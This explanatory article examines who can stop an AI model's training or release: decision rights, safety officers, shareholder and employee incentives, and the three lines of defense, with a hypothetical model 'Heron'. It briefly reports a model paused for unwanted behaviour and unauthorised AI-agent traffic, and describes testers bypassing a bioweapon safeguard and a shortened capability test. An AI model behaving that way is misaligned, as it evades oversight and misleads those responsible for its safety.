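# Who can stop a release: decision rights, safety officers and shareholder incentives inside AI companies

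## How an AI company decides to train, release or pause a model

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Several times a year, each of them decides whether to train a new model, let its own staff use it, and release it to customers. The company can also pause, which means stopping or delaying any of these steps to reduce risk.

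A company that pauses a model still has to pay for its rented chips, and its rivals keep working. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training that summer, and security work that brought "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Who can order such measures, and whether they could do so against the wishes of management, depends largely on ordinary corporate governance: who appoints whom, who must approve decisions, and who learns about a problem in time.

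### The people and the rules

Shareholders own a company and have a claim on its profits and usually a vote, but they do not run it. They elect directors, who form the board and owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Officers are the senior managers who run the company from day to day, such as the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the general counsel (the head lawyer). A founder who still runs the company is often a shareholder, director and officer at once. A head of safety usually reports to the chief executive, or to someone who does, so a head of safety who wants to stop a release usually has to oppose their own boss.

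Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company's activities affect, and a public benefit stated as the company's purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI turned its commercial business into one in October 2025, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This legal form allows directors to accept an expensive delay for the public's sake, but it doesn't require them to, and it gives nobody a veto. Anthropic published a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Stokel-Walker found it unclear from that document who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

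Most of the rules for these decisions are in a company's safety framework, its published account of how it assesses severe risks and decides what to do about them. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A framework typically describes some dangerous capabilities (such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon), sets thresholds, and specifies the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. It also assigns responsibility for testing, reviewing and deciding. Companies write these documents themselves, and Anthropic calls its own voluntary. Laws have begun to require something similar, and OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements.

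### One model, from training to release

Work on an imaginary model called Heron begins with a budget. Research leads propose a training run, the finance team works out what the chips and electricity will cost and which other projects would lose resources, and the chief executive approves the plan. If the sum is large enough, the board must approve it too. Safety staff may hear about the plan at this point, but they don't yet have a model to test.

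Training then has two phases. In pretraining, Heron learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. A model may already be running code and using tools during this second phase, so the company has to keep deciding whether to train it after the run starts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as a goal and does not claim to have reached it. Its older Preparedness Framework already calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the framework's Critical level, whether or not the company plans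 to release it.

Next, the company's staff start using Heron. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. This stage can last for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes staff using such models to write code, run experiments, and train, evaluate and monitor other models. Heron may therefore help to build its successor before any customer knows Heron exists.

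The internal version of Heron may also have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. It also notes that an internal system may be able to run code on company servers and change production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. The company accepts this because it controls the environment and knows the users.

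Internal deployment is the least formal step. It has no launch date or press release and, usually, no board meeting. A research lead, someone from security and someone from safety may make the decision among themselves. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of this stage appeared to be entirely absent. They proposed that each company create a board to oversee these decisions and a team to supervise how the model is used. Under Anthropic's current policy, when an internal deployment falls between two of the company's periodic risk reports, the next report must discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still seems reasonable. This is a real check, but it comes after the model has been in use. Companies can also pause internal use once it has begun. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access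 to a model that had behaved in unwanted ways, and later restored limited access.

Risk assessment runs alongside all this. Safety teams, and sometimes outsiders, test what Heron can do and try to break its safeguards. Then they estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), if that risk is too high, the developer should add safeguards and assess again, halt the deployment, or recall a model that is already out. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI undertakes to write down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. The results then go to management. At Anthropic, experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide. At OpenAI, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*,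 an internal group of safety leaders can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections, among other options, and the company's leadership decides.

By the time of general release, many people are involved in the decision. Product managers have a date, sales staff have customers waiting, finance has a revenue forecast, and the lawyers have their own concerns. The chief executive usually decides, and the board may or may not hear about it first. The company also decides how, and under what conditions, people get access. It can start with a small group, leave out a risky feature or limit what new users may do. As long as Heron runs on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people will have copies that it can't recall.

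This account of who takes part in the decision is partly an inference from how companies generally work. The published documents describe some roles much more fully than others. OpenAI's list of who may propose changes to its governance framework includes safety, security, compliance, legal and executive roles, but no head of product or head of finance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another company's rules for a four-member governance board, which also leaves out product and finance: its members are two responsible-AI executives, a head of technology risk and the general counsel. Product and finance still set the date and the budget, and a safety review has to fit within both.

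### The ladder of decision rights

A decision right is a recognised power over a decision. These rights vary in strength, and one dispute shows how much that matters.

Heron is due to launch on Tuesday. On the Friday before, testers get past its safeguard against questions about biological weapons in 3 of 40 attempts. A repair would take three weeks. The head of product wants to ship anyway, arguing that Heron would add little danger because a rival is about to launch a model that is no safer. This is known as the marginal risk argument. The head of safety wants to wait. The chief executive leans towards shipping.

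| Right of the head of safety | What it allows | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Learning what others have decided, and on what evidence | It ships on Tuesday. The head of safety knows why. |
| Consultation | Being heard before someone else decides | The chief executive reads a two-page objection and ships on Tuesday, perhaps with tighter limits for new users. |
| Approval | Giving or withholding a yes that the decision needs | It does not ship on Tuesday, unless somebody more senior may sign instead. |
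| Veto | Stopping the proposed release by refusing consent, with no way round for management | It waits until the repair works or the head of safety relents. |
| Halt | Stopping something already under way | Even if it shipped last week, the company takes it offline. |

The widest gap in authority is between consultation and approval. A head of safety without approval rights can influence the launch, but management can lawfully ignore their advice. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Who Can Say No?*, where recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing a concern does not count as the power to stop.

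A right to approve includes a veto only if nobody else can sign in the holder's place. If the chief executive can sign instead of the head of safety, the right is little more than consultation. Even a veto only works on a proposal that someone brings to its holder. A right to halt is meant for cases where nobody does, such as when the product team calls the new version a minor update that needs no review, or when staff have already been using Heron internally for two months.

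The same body can also have different rights over different decisions. Anthropic's board normally has a right to information, and it receives the risk report after the chief executive and the safety officer have approved it. But when marginal risk reasoning plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from both the board and an outside trust. Under that policy, the decision over Heron would need their approval if everyone admitted relying on marginal risk, the head of product's favourite argument.

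A halt also needs a rule for ending it, because whoever decides when work restarts controls how long the halt lasts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single project under a board that gets its powers from the US Congress. Any worried member of staff could trigger an initial stop, but longer stops would need more senior sign-off. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present a safety case to the board. Actual practice is looser. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that OpenAI restored access to its paused internal model against a standard that nobody had really formalised.

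### Questions to ask of any right to say no

A safety officer's title and seniority alone don't show much about whether that person can stop a release. Two companies could both give their head of safety a veto over releases, and the veto might be binding at one and have no practical effect at the other. A few questions help to distinguish the two cases.

A veto over the chief executive is worth less if the chief executive can appoint or dismiss the person who holds it. A reorganisation can have the same effect as a dismissal. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports from August. A few months earlier, the company's governance framework had listed the Head of Preparedness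 among the people who could propose changes to the framework.

The power to stop a release also depends on when the evidence arrives. A head of safety who sees the test results three weeks before launch can ask for a repair, but one who sees them the night before can only ask for a last-minute halt that would cause a scandal. Sometimes the company has the evidence but nobody has put it together. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A right to halt would not have helped in June, because its holder would not have known there was anything to stop.

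If the head of safety is ill or the tests are inconclusive, whether a model is released depends on the company's default rule. The model may launch on schedule unless somebody objects, or it may be held until somebody clears it. OpenAI has a rule of the second kind for the most serious alerts about models in training and testing. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The pause is not automatic, so it depends on staff answering the page and acting on it.

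The power to override a veto deserves as much scrutiny as the veto itself. Most organisations will want someone to be able to overrule a mistaken veto, so it matters who that person is and whether the override is recorded. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to record the warning and the name of the person who overrode it before acting. They also want to keep the objector's name out of the public version, so that a junior employee can object without being punished. Anthropic does part of this. Its chief executive and safety officer must send their decision to the board and the trust together with the internal feedback, so the directors can at least read the criticism that management chose not to follow.

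Finally, it matters who pays the person who can stop a release, and whether they are paid in salary or shares. Suppose the head of safety owns $2 million of company shares, and a three-week delay would lower the share price by 5%. Delaying the release would then cost that person $100,000, at least temporarily. A fixed salary would remove that problem, but colleagues who wanted the launch would still control the person's promotion and next year's budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going through. For outside supervisors, they propose a common fund, so that no company pays the people who check it.

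They also ask, more bluntly, whether anyone has ever used the power. They call an unused and untested stop authority "a claim, not a fact". This is a little harsh on a company where early warnings work so well that nobody needs the stop, and they concede that a high count of stops proves nothing either. They would look instead at how many decisions changed after a challenge.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

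Theory can show which way incentives push and why a sensible person might still release a model, but not how strong those incentives are in a given company. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on half a dozen theories of governance for their proposals and accept that none of them establishes that the proposals would work. Company documents and laws show who holds a right on paper. Studies of banks, airlines and other industries cover many more firms and years, but not AI companies. Surveys record what experts believe. Outside ratings are useful, but they mostly grade what companies have written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, gave the documents of the company with the four-member board 90% for having a risk committee in management, 75% for rules on go/no-go decisions, and 0% for naming an owner for each risk.

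Reports of actual decisions are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them, and they often come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's account of its pause in training, for example, shows that the company stopped something expensive. But it refers to the decision-maker throughout as "we", so readers cannot tell whether a safety officer forced the pause on a reluctant management or the chief executive had wanted it from the start. Only the first would show that someone other than management could stop the work. Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the companies do not have to make very much public, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker.

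No controlled experiment on these arrangements in real AI companies appears to exist. It would require a fair number of similar companies, some of them chosen at random to give their head of safety a veto. There are only a handful of frontier companies, and it is hard to see why any of them would agree to take part.

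## Why a pause that is good for society can be bad for shareholders

When a company pauses a model, its shareholders bear much of the cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who own none of its shares. The shareholders may therefore have good financial reasons to oppose a pause that society should want, even if everyone is honest and agrees about the danger.

### A model of the conflict

Suppose a pause lowers the chance of a disaster by *d* and costs shareholders *C*. Let *V* be the value of the company and *H* the harm that the disaster would do to society. Shareholders can lose at most *V*. If the disaster would wipe out the company, the pause saves them *d × V* on average, so they gain only if *d × V* exceeds *C*. Society gains if *d × H* exceeds its own cost of delay. The threshold for *d* is therefore each side's cost divided by what it stands to lose.

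Suppose the company that built Heron is worth $1 trillion. Suppose also that a pause would cost its shareholders and society $5 billion each, and that a disaster would do $100 trillion of harm (all these numbers are invented). Shareholders should want the pause if *d* is above 0.5%, while society should want it if *d* is above 0.005%, a threshold a hundred times lower. If *d* is 0.1%, the pause spares society $100 billion of expected harm for $5 billion. It spares shareholders only $1 billion of expected losses for the same cost, so they would rather release Heron.

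If a rival wins over some of Heron's customers during the pause and Heron loses 2% of *V*, or $20 billion, *C* rises to $25 billion and the shareholders' threshold rises to 2.5%. Society's threshold hardly moves, because the rival's owners gain most of what Heron's owners lose. At a *d* of 1%, the pause would be worth $1 trillion to society but would still be a bad deal for the shareholders.

A more valuable company has much the same problem. If *V* doubles to $2 trillion, the fixed $5 billion shrinks to 0.25% of the company, but a 2% loss to the rival is still 2%, so the threshold only falls to 2.25%. Real companies are in this range. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the opening share price on November 19, 2026 briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Counting only outstanding shares gives a lower value. The company's filing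 lists 13.09 billion of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range*), which were worth about $1.3 trillion at the November 19 closing price of just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The result changes if rivals would cause the same harm anyway, as the head of product argued about Heron, and the size of the change depends on the kind of disaster. Suppose the danger is that criminals will misuse Heron, and nine in ten of them would succeed with the rival's model if Heron were paused. The pause then prevents only a tenth of the harm, and society's threshold rises tenfold to 0.05%. If all of them would succeed with the rival's model, the pause prevents none of the harm and society shouldn't pay for it.

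Accidents are different because each model adds its own risk. Suppose Heron and the rival's model each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by getting out of control. With both in use, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%. With Heron held back, it is 1%. The pause lowers the risk by almost a full percentage point, even though the rival's model is just as dangerous. So a company that relies on the marginal risk argument has to show that the same harm would happen without its model, not just that a rival is equally careless.

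If both companies paused together, neither would lose customers to the other, and the criminals could not switch companies. The shareholders' threshold would fall back to 0.5%, which is a large improvement, but the threshold would still be far above society's.

The least reliable number in the example is society's cost of delay. Customers often get more from a product than they pay for it, and a delayed model could mean delayed medical research. If the pause cost society $500 billion, society's threshold would be 0.5%, the same as the shareholders' threshold when no rival is gaining on them. At any higher cost, society would have less reason to pause than those shareholders do. The conflict is clearest when the pause is short and the possible harm is enormous. Nobody can measure *d* precisely, and many of the people who estimate it own shares in the company.

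### Where the pressure comes from

Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000. People harmed by the company can claim its assets, but not its shareholders' houses. Almost every large business depends on this rule because it lets people invest in companies they don't run. But once the harm exceeds *V*, a disaster ten times worse costs shareholders nothing more. In the example, other people bear $99 trillion of the $100 trillion in harm.

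*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014), by the law professors Armour and Gordon, examines this problem in banks. They argue that the threat of damages does little to deter a company that would already be bankrupt when the claims arrived. Regulation could fill the gap, but they warn that companies focused on their share price may find it cheaper to lobby for weaker rules than to reduce the harm. Their earlier lecture slides, *Corporate Governance and Systemic Externalities* (2012), list three conditions under which maximising the share price roughly serves society: the stock market must be efficient, investors must be able to spread their risks, and law and regulation must make the company pay for the harm it does. The last condition fails when a company could cause more damage than it is able to pay for.

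Competition raises *C*, and the 2% in the example may be too low for AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the use of AI to build better AI the core of the business plan, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If better models speed up work on their successors, a rival that gains three months could turn them into a longer lead. Mowshowitz writes that the prospectus also treats slowing down as something the whole industry would do, not Anthropic alone.

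A company must also keep paying for its computing contracts during any delay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments are spread over about two decades. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes much of its cloud spending no matter how little it uses.

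Some contracts are more flexible. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on the company's finances, cites one under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a 90-day pause, it would still owe about $3.75 billion for those 90 days and would have to find new chips before it could resume.

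Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, or nearly $5 billion a quarter. Halting all that work for three months would have wasted roughly that much if the chips had stood idle. But the company could have used some of them to serve customers or test safeguards, so the loss would have been smaller.

Delaying a release has a different cost, because existing models keep earning money but revenue may stop growing. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. If a delay had kept revenue flat, the company would have taken in $5.4 billion less in the third quarter. That figure probably overstates the loss too, because new models weren't the only cause of the growth and a company with fewer sales needs fewer chips. Still, the invented $5 billion doesn't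 look absurd.

Anthropic has also committed to spend more on computing than its customer contracts guarantee in revenue. Those contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June 2026, Kahn reports, and many customers can cut their use or leave on short notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company wrote of its commitments. Investors are counting on that growth too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June 2026, cites an estimate by the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation that spring made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. When investors expect this much growth, a delay can lower the share price far more than the lost sales alone would, because investors may take it as a sign of slower growth for years.

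Employees who own shares face the same pressure. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity when it went public, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is an average of about $44 million each. Early hires hold far more, with at least 400 of them holding $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. If a delay cut the share price by 2%, an employee with the average holding would lose about $880,000.

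The timing of share sales matters as much as the size of the holding. *"An important barometer for investors' AI appetite"* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who plans to sell next month loses money if a delay lowers the price before then, but loses nothing on those shares if a disaster happens a year later, so no value of *d* makes the pause profitable for that employee. An employee who has to hold the shares for five years has at least some financial reason to worry about the disaster.

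Stock options weaken even that reason. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $80 and the shares trade at $97, the holder loses the same $17 whether the shares fall to $70 or to nothing, but gains from every dollar they rise. Options therefore reward risk more than shares do. Bot Mutiny found that Anthropic's filing lists about 1.77 billion shares under options and another 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later.

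Great wealth could also make employees braver, since someone with $40 million can afford to resign in protest. Employees would suffer from a worldwide disaster like everyone else. Fore reports that Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they would keep only a fifth of what a faster release earned them. They may still care a great deal about how much they can give away.

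Boards often pay executives in shares to encourage them to take more risk. The usual reasoning, as Armour and Gordon describe it, is that an executive's career depends on one company, so the executive tends to be more cautious than investors who own pieces of hundreds. Paying in shares offsets that caution, which makes sense if the worst outcome is a failed product but much less sense if it could damage the whole economy. Armour and Gordon cite studies of the financial crisis that found the greatest risks at banks whose executives had the strongest share incentives. A bonus for launching on time is an even cruder incentive. An executive who gets $3 million if Heron launches this quarter loses that money if a three-week delay pushes the launch into the next one, and gets no bonus for preventing a disaster.

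### Why shareholders might still want to wait

Outside investors can't simply vote out a cautious management at Anthropic, because a company owned by the cofounders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any pressure from them has to come mainly through the share price and the company's need for money. Since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the harm to society. But in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the political scientist Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit gets expensive.

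If a pause makes customers trust a company more, the extra business reduces *C*, and in principle the pause could pay for itself. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that Anthropic lost a $200 million contract after refusing the US military unrestricted use of its models in early 2026, and told a court that billions in revenue were at risk. Its valuation nonetheless rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May. Revenue was growing very fast in those months, so the rise doesn't show that the refusal attracted anyone, only that a costly stand needn't ruin a company.

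The commentary's better point is that customers can reward only caution they can see. The refusal was in the news for weeks. By contrast, the rating organisation SaferAI lowered its score for Anthropic's risk management twice, in October 2024 and October 2025, and the author found no sign that investors cared. A delayed training run is even harder for customers to notice than a poor rating, unless the company announces the delay.

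Liability gives shareholders a stronger reason to be careful about harms that cost less than the company is worth. If a trillion-dollar company's model helps criminals do $50 billion of damage and a court makes the company pay for all of it, the shareholders bear the full cost despite their limited liability. But getting a court to order payment is difficult. Armour and Gordon note that victims generally cannot recover purely financial losses, and conclude that private law "does no job at all" for the wider damage caused by bank failures. An AI disaster might injure people or destroy property, where victims have better claims, so the comparison with banks may be too pessimistic in some cases.

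The same two professors also give the best argument that shareholders should want more caution. Many investors own a little of almost every large company. If one bank's failure damages the whole economy, these investors lose money on all their other holdings, and the bank's share price doesn't reflect those losses. They should therefore want its managers to take less risk than would maximize its share price.

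Suppose the disaster would destroy Heron's company and another $20 trillion of share value around the world. Investors who own an equal slice of every company would together lose $21 trillion. Because they also own the rival, they lose nothing when $20 billion of business moves to it, so their *C* is only $5 billion. Their threshold is about 0.024%, compared with 2.5% for someone who owns Heron's company alone. It is still almost five times society's threshold, because some of the harm falls on people and things outside the stock market.

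How much this helps depends on who owns and who controls the company. An AI company's founders and staff have much of their wealth in it, while some large investors also have other interests. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%, Dina reports, and both sell it computing power. Google also builds competing models, so a pause at Anthropic could bring Google new customers but lower the value of its Anthropic shares. OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares until 2027, according to Stan, so ordinary index funds can't yet gain from business that moves to it.

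In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also spread caution through a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that "almost without fail" those companies then take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

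This mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence for it is the recollection of a chief executive with a large stake in the answer, and the essay gives no figures to support it. The mechanism also fits published tests better than pauses. A rival can copy a test for a few million dollars and perhaps attract better staff, whereas copying a pause could cost it billions, and it can win customers by continuing to release models.

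Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and his plan reflects the difference in cost between admitting outside evaluators and slowing down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. He wanted the industry to set common limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. By November he reported some voluntary first steps towards a wider set of proposed rules that include limits on speed.

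### Proposals to change the incentives

One proposal, familiar from banking, is to defer pay: the company holds back part of a bonus or a block of shares for several years and cancels it if serious harm comes to light. This addresses the problem of the employee who wants to sell next month, since that employee would now lose money in a later disaster. It doesn't address the gap between *V* and *H*, because someone with deferred shares still loses money if a rival takes 2% of the business.

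Removing rewards for launching a model on time is simpler. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for people who challenge a decision, and the company could do the same for the executives who make it. That would cost almost nothing and remove one personal reason to hurry, but any shares the executives own would still give them another.

Compulsory liability insurance would make AI companies pay for part of the risk every year. Suppose an insurer covers Heron's company for up to $50 billion and puts the chance of a full claim this year at 1%. The premium would be at least $500 million. A repair that halved the risk would save $250 million a year, which would give the company a financial reason to make it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's safeguards. But $250 million is small compared with the $25 billion cost of a pause, and no insurer could cover harm of $100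 trillion. Insurance could even make things worse if the premium stayed the same whatever the company did, because shareholders would no longer pay for the harm they caused.

Armour and Gordon would put some of the risk on the decision-makers. Their proposal for banks would make directors and officers liable to the company for damages if their misconduct contributed to large losses. Shareholders could sue on the company's behalf, even if it hadn't gone bankrupt. Armour and Gordon say they are much surer of the problem than of this solution. In an AI company, the proposal would also require a loss large enough to sue over but small enough that the courts and the company still functioned.

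The most practical suggestion is to pay for a pause in advance. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes that before approving a launch, the board should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay and find out whether stopping would cause a financial crisis. The exercise would show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and how the delay would affect cash, forecasts to investors and staff pay. Sharma chose 90 days as a stress test, not as the right length for every pause.

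Anthropic probably wouldn't need money set aside in advance to pause a release. Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion in October, and Stan reports that the share sale in November raised about $81 billion more. Even if a 90-day pause cost several times the $5 billion in the example, the company could pay for it. A smaller company that had borrowed heavily to buy chips might not be able to, so money set aside in advance could decide whether it can pause.

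With a reserve, nobody can argue on the Friday before the launch that the company can't afford a three-week pause. The reserve doesn't lower the shareholders' threshold, because the $25 billion is lost whether or not the company saved up for it. If management has also told investors to expect occasional delays, the share price should fall less when a pause happens.

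## The three lines of defense, applied to an AI company

Even if a company can afford to delay a release, someone has to notice that the model is too dangerous and tell someone with the power to hold it back. Banks divide responsibility for risk among the people who run the business, a separate staff who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who check both. They call this the three lines of defense, and several researchers want AI companies to adopt it.

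### From banks to other industries

Nobody knows for certain who invented the three lines. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, mentions theories that they came from the military, sport or quality control. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, suggested something similar in 1999. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, from either Britain's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. Bank regulators began to recommend the arrangement after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which poor risk management had helped to cause, and it became much more popular.

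The Institute of Internal Auditors published the best-known version of the three lines of defense in 2013, then revised it in 2020 and renamed it the Three Lines Model. In the revision, the first two lines belong to management, while the third, internal audit, reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators provide a further check.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the three lines of defense said their organisation used them. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said theirs did, rising to 96% at financial institutions.

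Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, and their popularity doesn't show that they do. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But perceived risk may fall after an audit even if actual risk doesn't.

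### Who does what

| Line | Who, in an AI company | Their job | Whom they report to | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads, product managers and the executives above them | Build and release models, and manage the risks | The chief executive and the board | Leave the risks to somebody else |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance staff | Advise the developers, monitor them and challenge them | The chief executive and the board's risk committee | Take over the developers' decisions |
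| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the board can trust the work of the other two | The board's audit committee | Run the operations they audit |

Schuett gives the first responsibility for risk to the people closest to it. At a research company, the lead of each project has to identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, and reduce the danger. Managers of whole research areas are above the project leads, and one executive, such as the chief scientific officer, is at the top. Schuett advises against splitting the top job between two executives because that can dilute responsibility. In Heron's case, the person most eager to finish the model would also have to look for reasons not to release it.

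The risk staff help the developers with expertise they lack, for instance by drafting procedures or explaining the law. They also check whether those procedures work. A chief risk officer, the most senior manager for risk, is responsible for the whole process. When Schuett wrote in 2022, most big technology companies already had a risk team, but these teams focused mainly on lawsuits and reputation. He would rather widen their job than create a separate AI risk team, because having two teams might make it unclear who was responsible for what.

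Schuett would mostly avoid giving this oversight to technical safety, ethics and policy teams because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that did use them would first have to explain the wider job to them.

Internal audit means a permanent unit with its own chief, not every check a company carries out on itself. Its staff can check whether the company follows its own rules, search for dangers that nobody has listed, or hire outsiders to attack a model's safeguards. They should also audit the three lines of defense. Large technology companies already have internal auditors but would need to teach some of them about AI, while a smaller AI developer might have to create the unit.

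The board hears from three sources. The developers report the test results and the level of risk, and the chief risk officer gives the risk committee a separate account. The chief audit executive tells the audit committee how reliable management's reports are. Directors who don't work for the company full-time depend heavily on executives for information, and executives may prefer to give them good news. Internal audit gives these directors an ally inside the company who does not answer to management.

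Schuett expects this to reduce risk in three ways. Assigning every risk to somebody should expose risks that nobody was managing, or that two teams had each left to the other. Auditors should find safety practices that look good on paper but don't work, which he considers one of the best arguments for the arrangement. A better-informed board should oversee management more effectively. Schuett accepts that these benefits are theoretical. Able and honest staff might find many of the same problems without the three lines, and a company that has the three lines might still miss them if its staff are timid.

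The three lines model doesn't give anyone a veto. It allocates tasks, and on the ladder of decision rights it gives risk staff and auditors information and a chance to be heard. Schuett places legal and compliance staff in the second line if they only advise, and in the first if they have the power to decide. A company can give its chief risk officer a veto over releases, but it has to write a separate rule to do so. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, can likewise only recommend.

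### How a weakened test gets past everyone

Suppose Heron's test for biological weapons consists of 50 difficult planning tasks. Under the company's rules, Heron gets ten tries at each task, and a task counts as solved if any try succeeds. If Heron solves 20 or more, it needs stronger safeguards, which would take three weeks to build. The full test takes nine days, and the launch is in five days. The research lead cuts the test to one try per task.

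Suppose Heron has a 6% chance of succeeding on each try, and the tries are independent. With one try per task, it solves about 3 of the 50 tasks. With ten tries, its chance of solving a given task is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, so it solves about 23. Heron is far below the threshold of 20 on the short test but would probably cross it on the full one. The report to management correctly lists the threshold and a score of 3 out of 50.

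The engineer who ran the test knows about the cut and should tell the risk team and the research lead's manager. But the research lead writes the engineer's performance review, and both of them own shares that could lose value if the release is delayed. The engineer may also see nothing worth reporting, since people often cut tests to save time. If the engineer stays silent, everyone else has to rely on documents that don't mention the problem.

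The risk staff should compare the test the company ran with the test its rules require. If they read only the summary, they will see a comfortable pass. Schuett, citing Zhivitskaya's research, writes that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. If they do notice that the test was cut, the chief risk officer should tell both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The warning can still go no further if the chief executive wants to launch on time or the committee doesn't meet until next month.

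Internal auditors would probably find out too late. They choose most of their work from a yearly plan, and Heron's test may not be on it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample plan that allows 100 days for auditing one dangerous-capability test. It also describes a faster review for urgent problems, which still takes six to eight weeks. Even if the auditors started at once, Heron would have been on sale for more than a month before they finished.

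The audit committee would learn from their report that Heron had passed a test it would probably have failed, and the board could still order management to restrict the model or take it offline. But the finding might not reach the committee. The auditors might not have permission to see the test logs, or might not understand why ten tries give such a different result from one. The head of audit might also soften the report after talking to the chief executive.

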